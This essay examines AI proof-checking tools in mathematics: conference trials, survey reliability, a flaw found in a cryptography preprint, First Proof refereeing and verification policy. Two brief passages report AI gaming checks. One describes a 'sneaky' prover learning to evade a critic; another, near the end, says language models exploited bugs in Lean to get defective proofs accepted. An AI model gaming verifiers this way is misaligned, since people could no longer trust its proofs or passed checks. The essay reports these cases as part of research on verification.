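Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML's figure was three times as high because its papers may be less rigorous. They describe the figure as covering more than a third of respondents' papers, but *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, says it covers only authors whose papers contained theory.

Some of the errors would have been serious. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" in how they applied a tool. Fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages of technical material. Another author had given an invalid proof of a simple, true lemma. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said he learned from the feedback that his algorithm had a subtle but fatal bug, which he fixed in time. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University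 had an error that was easy to fix, but writing up the fix took him two hours.

The tool also found many smaller mistakes that could mislead a reader, such as missing absolute value signs, reversed inequalities and off-by-one counts.

Authors reported three main kinds of failure: the tool made mistakes about dates and recent work, misread PDFs, and called sound proofs wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have addressed the first two with better search and PDF reading, and are still working on the third. STOC's *Experimental Program* had warned authors that the tool lacked specialist knowledge, such as "folklore" results that everyone in a field knows but nobody cites, and so might wrongly flag steps that relied on such results.

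### How far to trust the surveys

People who volunteer for a trial may be more interested in AI than their colleagues, though this matters less at STOC, where Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report that authors had opted in over 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. A bigger problem is that authors whose proof the tool had saved may have been more likely to answer the survey than authors who had found little of use. At ICML, the survey received 733 replies, about one for every six papers reviewed.

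The published figures are also inconsistent. The retrospective by Jayaram and colleagues counts 869 replies from ICML authors, of whom 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The later paper gives 90.7% of 733. Leaving out some replies is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smaller sample has more positive answers (about 665) than the larger one (about 637). The two figures probably count different answers, or one of them is wrong. For STOC, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that 97% of respondents who agreed to let Google publish their answers found the feedback helpful, while Deisenroth and colleagues give 94%.

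Without a comparison group, the surveys can't show how many of the errors would have been found without the tool. Authors often reread a paper just before a deadline, and many could have asked a public chatbot to check it. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *ICML Experimental Program using Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that STOC authors considered the tool meaningfully better than public alternatives, but this was an impression they gave after seeing what PAT had found. A conference could get better evidence by randomly choosing which volunteers receive feedback before the deadline, then having experts look for errors in both groups' submissions.

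Authors also judged the flags on their own papers. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff write that participants could readily tell useful comments from invented ones because they were experts, but no one else appears to have checked these judgements. An author who wrongly dismissed a correct flag would have reported a false alarm, and one who believed a false alarm and spent two hours rewriting a sound proof could have reported a substantive gap. The 11.6% could therefore include some false alarms and omit some real errors.

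The surveys give the least information about how much work false alarms create for authors. Deisenroth and colleagues say the tool is meant to act as a "high-precision filter", but the published results don't include its precision. They also omit how many flags a typical author received, how many were false, and how long the false ones took to dismiss. An author could call the feedback mostly factual after one false alarm among five flags or after ten among 50.

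Independent researchers would find it hard to measure the reviews' precision without authors handing over their own copies. To protect unpublished work, Google promised not to store STOC papers, and in the later NeurIPS trial it promised to delete papers and feedback within a week of the programme's end. The STOC organisers also asked authors to talk to them before sharing a review publicly. This gave the organisers a chance to put mistakes in context, but it may also have discouraged public criticism.

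Google researchers have an interest in these results, since they built the tool, helped to run the trials and wrote the accounts, some of them jointly with the conferences' organisers. This makes percentages from a selected group less useful, especially when the accounts differ. Authors' reports of fatal bugs are no less believable, because an author gains little by admitting that a proof was invalid.

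Later trials have added little. For NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, Google improved the tool's search and fact-checking to try to reduce invented claims. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues write in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents "reported an improvement in performance". They don't explain whether this means the tool's performance or something else.

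### A test on known errors

Jayaram and colleagues also tested the tool on SPOT, a benchmark of papers with verified mistakes that led to corrections or retractions. They used the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with an error in an equation or proof, which had 29 such errors in total. The tool found 89.7% of the errors, while a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55.2%. The researchers used a language model to check whether each report contained the known error, and one of them reviewed the results.

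One of the papers, about dual Banach spaces, contained a false claim about certain linear maps. The single call accepted the claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample, exposing a gap that invalidates the paper's main theorem.

The test measures recall but not precision. The tool also used more computation than the single call, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the paper into segments. Making several calls and having another model merge their reports might have done nearly as well.

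Because the sample contains only 29 errors, the tool's true recall on papers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Recall could be lower on new papers, because these errors are public and their corrections may be in the model's training data. In Barkallah and colleagues' test, critics using a different method missed a much larger share of the disclosed errors.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these papers' authors would have caught the error if they had used the tool. This assumes that they would have recognised the correct flag among the others and accepted it. The test also used a newer model than the ones authors had at STOC and ICML, so the 89.7% figure doesn't apply to the feedback those authors received.

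Papers with published corrections may not be typical of drafts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces MathErrataBench, which starts from corrections that authors made in later versions of their own preprints. The corrected errors may be closer to those an author needs to find before submission, because many never reached a journal.

### Accounts from outside Google

Some people doubted the tool before the first trial. When Kelk (2025) told Lean users about the plan in *theoretical computer science / STOC automated reviews*, one replied that the tool only checked that each claim had a proof sketch. The bugs that authors later described suggest it did more, since finding them took more than noticing that a proof was there. When Woodruff invited authors to take part in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, a reader asked whether anyone had tried the tool on the bogus proofs that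 theorists often receive about P versus NP, a famous open problem. Google's published accounts don't report such a test.

Independent testing became easier on 14 October 2026, when Google opened the tool to the public under the name Deep Review. By then it had given feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts, according to *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026). *No. 030* (Torres, 2026) reports that users get two free reviews a week. An early independent assessment, *A review of Google’s AI paper checker* (Byrnes, 2026), calls the tool "impressive, flawed, and historic".

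Mathematicians also check their own work with general-purpose models. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol about a paper on semigroups that he had published with a former student in 2023. According to its response, the proof of one theorem misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. Castillo-Ramirez already knew the error was real because his co-author had pointed it out a few months earlier.

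One reader has used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. He values the method mainly because he can verify a specific counterexample in minutes, while checking every proof in a paper could take weeks. The result is encouraging, but with only five flags, the true precision could plausibly be as low as about 50%. He also doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

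Many authors may already use AI to check their proofs before submission. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues have privately told him they run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He also describes a study he worked on, in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv.

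| Result of the search | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The number of papers with major errors fell from 39 to two. Despite the small count, chance is unlikely to explain the whole change, because minor errors also fell by almost half. Gehrunger thinks the drop is probably because some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the errors it found. He adds that more of the recent papers are partly written by AI, and that errors in AI-written arguments may be harder for a model to detect.

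Even if he is right, the real error rate may have fallen by less than these figures suggest. Authors who check their drafts with a model remove errors that models can find, and the study also used a model to find errors. Mistakes that both models miss stay in the papers but are not counted. The search was also designed to find false theorems, so it would miss a wrong proof of a true one, which Castillo-Ramirez seems to have had in his own paper.

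*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an error that repeated checks missed. A mathematician, Q. Tang, used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two ways of constructing a basis give the same result. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the draft, but another AI checker, OSVerify, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

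If those three reviews had been independent, each with a 60% chance of finding the error, all three would have missed it only about 6% of the time. Reviews by related models are probably not independent, so an author who runs the same critic three times learns less than this calculation would imply. However, this is a single case, and OSVerify's developers, who reported it, had a reason to choose one in which their tool did well.

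The example also shows why an author should check a proof again after repairing it. The NeurIPS trial allowed only one run per paper, so authors who rewrote a section because of a flag had to check the new text some other way. Price is no longer much of an obstacle to repeating a check, since Bianchi and colleagues put the cost of running their own checker at less than $0.50 a paper. The greater burden is the time an author spends dealing with the flags.

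Some mathematicians object to using AI to check proofs, however accurate it is. A reader of Gehrunger's article replied that mathematicians should refuse to use these models because of the companies' effects on society and the environment.

Jayaram and colleagues also point out that authors who remove the obvious mistakes from a weak paper can make it look stronger than it is, so reviewers may have to work harder to tell it from a good one. The remaining errors will be the ones the author's critic didn't flag, and if a reviewer runs the same critic, it probably won't flag them either.

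## Mathematicians checking other people's proofs

A referee does not remember the proof as its author does. When a critic flags a bound as missing, the referee has to search for it, and may not recognise it if people in the field state it in an unfamiliar way. A false alarm therefore takes the referee longer to rule out than it takes the author, and the referee is more likely to believe it.

Outside readers see only what is on the page, which helps them notice overclaims, where a theorem states more than its proof shows. An author who is sure of the theorem may never check it against the proof. *K2-Horizon* counts 224 overclaims among the 717 defects in its collection of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. In one of them, a theorem states that a method's error is of order h⁴, where h is the step size, but expanding the formula gives h³. Halving h would then cut the error about eightfold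 instead of sixteenfold.

A referee who uses an AI critic is still responsible for the verdict, even if they reject a correct paper because the critic was wrong. Under the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reviewers should follow the publisher's rules on AI, disclose how they used it, and take responsibility for any significant recommendation.

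Confidentiality limits how a referee can use AI, because a submitted paper belongs to someone else. A referee shouldn't risk leaking it unless its authors have accepted that risk. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on unpublished research problems. They asked contributors not to give the problems to AI systems before the test, except through services that retain no data. No such service offered one of OpenAI's strongest models, so it couldn't be used in the preliminary trials.

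The organisers of that test published the problems and solutions only after the referees had finished. The cryptography preprint discussed below and the proofs that OpenAI released itself were already public when the arguments over them began, so the people checking them could show them to any model or colleague. A referee often can't share a confidential submission with either.

### A fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint

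*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., February 2026) describes how an internal Google model found a fatal flaw in a preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. The preprint was about SNARGs, which are very short proofs that convince someone that the result of a long computation is correct without their having to repeat it. Cryptographers had tried for decades to build SNARGs for a broad class of problems from standard assumptions alone. Guan and Yogev claimed to have done so using only the assumption that a problem called learning with errors is hard.

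The researchers didn't simply ask the model to check the proof, because they expected a superficial answer. Their prompt made it criticise its own review twice:

1. Review the paper, looking only for errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticise that review, verify every derivation in it, and look for invented or trivial errors.
3. Write a revised review.
4. Criticise the revised review and make sure it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
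5. Write the final review.

The model could call a proof complete only if it had verified every step, and it had to tag every gap or unproved assumption.

The final review found that Guan and Yogev's construction does not fully meet their own definition. The method uses random numbers to turn a long proof into a short digest, which they call a shadow. Under their definition, two valid proofs that agree on the part being examined must produce the same shadow for every choice of random numbers, but their construction achieves this only for almost every choice.

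"Almost every" is not enough, because an attacker can control the random numbers. If one choice in 2¹⁰⁰ is bad, an honest user will practically never hit it by accident, but an attacker can look for it. The security proof assumed that each shadow was unique, so an attacker with a bad choice might be able to forge an argument for a false statement.

Woodruff and colleagues sent the critique to two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who reviewed both the paper and the model's output and agreed that the flaw was fatal. A reader can confirm the mismatch by comparing two passages, but to establish that it is fatal, they also have to read the security proof and see that it needs the stronger property. If the proof didn't need that property, Guan and Yogev could have repaired the paper by weakening the definition.

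Guan and Yogev accepted the finding and added a note in red to the preprint. According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, they said they didn't know how to fix the bug, and eventually dropped the main claim while saving other parts of the work.

The flaw was almost certainly real, since the people with the most to lose agreed with the critic and co-wrote the account of the case. We know much less about how often a critic does this well. Woodruff and colleagues describe one paper and don't report how many others they tried. They also don't report what a plain prompt found in the same paper, so we can't tell whether the self-criticism made the difference. Jain and Jin noticed that the model produced some "noise", meaning less relevant issues. zkSecurity, a firm that sells its own AI tool for reviewing code, points out that the noise could include false alarms, and that neither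 the model nor the full prompt is public.

Jain and Jin saw the critique before they judged the paper, so the case also can't show whether they would have found the flaw without it. Researchers could test this by giving half the experts the preprint alone and half the preprint with the critique, but they would need a paper whose flaw wasn't already well known.

### First Proof

First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone had a week to attempt the ten problems before the organisers released the solutions. OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February. Scientific American reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed six of them had a high chance of being correct, and that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

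Six days later, OpenAI put the number at five or more and said that its attempt at problem 2, which it had first thought likely correct, now looked wrong. It changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI had used an exchange between its model and ChatGPT to help verify the attempts, so AI checking was part of the process that had judged the proof likely correct. The people who corrected OpenAI had a great advantage over most referees, because the problem's contributors had by then published a correct solution.

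The magazine described most submissions to the first round as "very convincing nonsense". For the second round, in June, the organisers recruited 30 specialists as referees. Harvard FAS reports that they considered human referees essential because AI can take unconventional routes to a solution and can invent things. Four systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, who met for two days at Harvard. "Grading an AI-generated solution is kind of a painful, thankless task," Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

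Abouzaid and colleagues told the referees to ask of any gap whether they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the proof needed minor revisions, and if not, major ones. This is a practical way to separate an omission in the exposition from a real gap, but the answer depends on how well the referee knows the field. An AI critic's statement that a gap is "easily filled" can't replace that knowledge, but if the critic fills the gap, the referee can check its work.

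Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions gave meticulous detail for the routine parts and little for the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key step to "standard arguments" without giving any, or cited papers that didn't contain the result.

Proofs are awkward to check when easy lines take up most of the page. A checker who gives every line equal time spends the least on the hard lines, where the proof is most likely to fail. A critic could help by pointing to the short line the argument depends on, or by quoting what a cited paper really proves. Checking citations is an unsolved problem, though. Some of the systems tried to check their own citations, and the referees still found many failures.

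Several solutions to problem 2 of this round were also very close to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, and copied its terminology and even its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human submission like this would have been flagged for plagiarism. A critic that looks only for invalid steps would not have flagged the copying.

Even specialists who read the same short proof often disagreed. To build their test of proof critics, Barkallah and colleagues first removed one system whose proofs contained many errors, which left 29 or 30 solutions, and then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Some of the other cases may have been disputes over whether a proof needed minor or major revisions, but this much disagreement suggests that a referee who disagrees with a critic could often find a colleague who agrees with it.

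In the third round, in October, scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that declined a problem got zero (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading an incorrect proof. ProofCouncil, the system with its own critic, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Another system, Siege, declined five and solved three of the other five. These counts include proofs with small, easily corrected errors.

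A journal could penalize authors who submit machine-written proofs that turn out to be wrong. Authors lose little when such a proof is wrong, so they have little reason to hold back doubtful ones. A penalty would give them a reason to run a critic on a proof before submitting it.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

In August 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean versions of the principal results. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on these proofs and found no surviving confirmed error in any principal result. Mikołaj Sienicki works at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology, and Krzysztof Sienicki holds a chair of theoretical physics at an organisation called Naturally Intelligent Systems. They organised and contributed to the project that produced the reports, and they acknowledge that they are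 not independent of the record they assess. They also used generative AI to help write and check their article.

The reports vary widely in depth, and three of the ten chapters have only one report each. On chapter 8, which proves a sharp inequality, one reviewer recommended minor revisions and another recommended major ones. The second reviewer found no error but thought the proof was too compressed to verify in full. Sienicki and Sienicki record the chapter as incompletely verified and refuse to average the two opinions, because that would hide the specific steps that still need work.

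In Chapter 6, the extracted text lost a bar from the condition of a lemma. The lemma requires the average probability of failure to exceed a threshold δ, but without the bar the condition refers to success instead. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and δ is 0.3, the altered condition holds and the real one doesn't. The altered lemma even has a counterexample, so a careful checker who worked only from the extracted text could have verified the objection and been certain of it.

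Sienicki and Sienicki don't say whether a person or a model first raised this objection. They took part in the chapter 6 audit, so their account is first-hand, but it also describes their own mistake and its correction. OpenAI's typeset manuscript is public, so anyone can look for the bar. The Lean version of the chapter's main result couldn't settle the matter, because a theorem can be true while a lemma in the written proof is wrong.

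A critic can also raise a false alarm by comparing a proof with another proof instead of with the statement to be proved. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed every error that an AI judge had reported in a set of machine-written proofs. They overturned three because the judge had compared the proofs with a longer human proof that also covered the case of cubes. The statement didn't ask about cubes, so the proofs weren't missing anything. The experts noticed this because they went back to the statement, as the auditors in chapter 6 went back to the typeset page.

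Other people's research has supported some of the ten results without anyone rereading the original proofs. Chapter 7 is about the difficulty of finding an approximate solution to a problem about grids of points. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Song later proved a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's if the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions. Chapter 4 refutes a conjecture by giving an infinite family of counterexamples. Zhou, working independently of OpenAI but with help from one of its models, found a single pair that is a counterexample. This confirms that the conjecture is false, but not that the whole family exists.

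### Whether referees should use critics

Referees already have more to read than they can manage, and AI is adding to it. The Leiden Declaration warns that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs, and that this puts growing pressure on the review system. The people at zkSecurity expect AI-assisted papers to overwhelm conferences, and see AI review as one possible answer. The cryptography case supports the use of AI review, because the model found the kind of flaw in a public preprint that referees are supposed to catch.

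Machine-learning conferences have the most experience with AI reviews, though they receive far more submissions than mathematics journals and judge experiments as well as proofs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) opposes AI-written reviews but reports evidence on both sides. The AAAI 2026 conference supplied an AI review of papers alongside the human ones. In a large survey, people preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

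Baumann and colleagues think conferences are introducing these tools before anyone has properly evaluated them. At ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. This shows that the feedback influenced reviewers, but not that it improved their judgment of the papers. People in other experiments often followed wrong advice, so the revisions could have made the reviews better or worse.

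Their own results concern reviews that AI wrote in full. On 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, with an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.81 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Some of this agreement would be welcome for a proof, since every review should mention a false step. But reviewers who use the same critic may also miss the same errors. If two referees work independently and each has a 70% chance of finding a particular error, both miss it 9% of the time. If they both repeat what one critic found, and the critic has the same 70% chance, both miss it 30% of the time, and the editor still receives two reports that look like separate readings.

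Baumann and colleagues also had a model rewrite papers without changing the science, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions 0.45 points higher on average. The test measured overall ratings of machine-learning papers, so it doesn't show that better wording can hide an invalid step from a critic. But an author who can run the same critic as the referee could keep rewording a weak step until the critic no longer flags it. The "sneaky" prover of Kirchner and colleagues learned to do something similar.

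Conferences have different rules on whether reviewers may use language models. ICLR 2026 let reviewers use them to write reviews, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited them for the main reviewing tasks. ICML 2026 let authors choose whether their reviewers could use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, or not use one at all. Its organisers put watermarks in the PDFs to detect forbidden use. They caught about 1% of all reviews breaking a rule that the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. At ICLR 2026, a detection program classified 21% of reviews as written entirely by AI. At ICLR 2025, 56% of reviewers said they did not support official AI reviews.

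The Leiden Declaration leaves publishers to decide whether referees may use AI, so a referee has to check the journal's policy before using an AI critic. It also urges professional societies to take the lead in writing guidelines. The American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee have all produced related material. The declaration had 4,445 signatories by late November 2026. It grew out of a workshop in Leiden whose participants, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, found it hard to agree on a text.

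The declaration also asks authors to make refereeing easier by disclosing the tools they used, giving precise references, and supplying formal proofs where feasible. This shifts some of the work back to the people who chose to use AI. It also avoids the confidentiality problem, because authors may run a critic on their own paper and send the referee the result.

### More than people can read

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, addressing 372 open problems. It says people generally agree that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. A mathematician therefore can't accept or dismiss a manuscript because of where it came from.

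In the second round of First Proof, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days, or five years of full-time work for one person. In practice the work would have to go to hundreds of specialists, many of them in small fields, who have their own research to do. Checking would take longer if the manuscripts run to more than 12 pages.

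A critic could reduce this considerably if the aim were only to find errors. If it raised about 0.9 false alarms per manuscript, as Bianchi and colleagues' checker did on AI papers, and each took an hour to dismiss, the false alarms would take 80 working days. The critic would be well suited to mistakes that a person can confirm quickly once they are pointed out, like the sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three of the manuscripts within a day. But mathematicians would still have to read any proof they wanted to rely on, whether or not the critic had flagged it.

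The release divided mathematicians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a collection of more than 100 reactions, in which Ryan Alweiss welcomed the opportunities for working with AI and Tristan Humbert worried about the quality of the manuscripts and the disruption to young researchers' work. It also cites a report that a publisher removed 200 papers written in under a year by a statistician, who acknowledged using AI and defended the papers' quality. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* asks mathematicians not to produce piles of "AI slop" in areas they don't understand, which would also spare other people from having to check it.

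Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) asks how mathematicians should respond to AI. He thinks the answer depends on what the tools can do. If AI proved unable to do even some research tasks, with human supervision and some rate of success, mathematicians could largely carry on as before. The First Proof results make that outcome hard to believe. Tao describes verification as the new bottleneck in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he says the amount of AI one can usefully employ before it produces slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is".

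Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that anyone who publishes a result from a language model should be responsible for verifying it. He wants them to supply a formal proof, the exact prompts and software used, and an explanation written by a person. He anticipates the objection that nobody asks this of other mathematicians, and replies that people who publish such results have done much less work and should face a higher burden of proof, partly to protect referees from large numbers of quickly generated papers.

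The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which two Lean organisations certified in November 2026, shows why formal checking may be the only option. Someone reading a line every ten seconds would need almost 24 years of full-time work to read it all, and would understand very little at that speed. A critic that wrongly flagged one line in 10,000 would raise 1,700 false alarms.

A person can still check what the proof claims. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. A specialist can compare this with the Lean statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. For the rest of the proof's correctness, they must rely on the checking program. Boldt notes that language models have found bugs in the core of Lean and other proof checkers and exploited them to get defective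 proofs accepted. Running the proof through a second checker, written by different people, reduces this risk.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee to Lean. The mathematician Asaf Karagila, however, doesn't trust Lean code from AI. He criticised an OpenAI preprint about the Partition Principle, a statement in set theory, without reading its Lean proof, which a model had written, and he had no intention of reading it. Karagila (2026) recounts that some people thought this was reason enough to disregard everything else he said about the paper.

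Even someone who trusts the code may want to know why the theorem is true, which is what Boldt's human-written explanation is for. A model could draft such an explanation for a 17-million-line proof, but a reader would have to check that it matches the proof, because Lean can't check ordinary prose.
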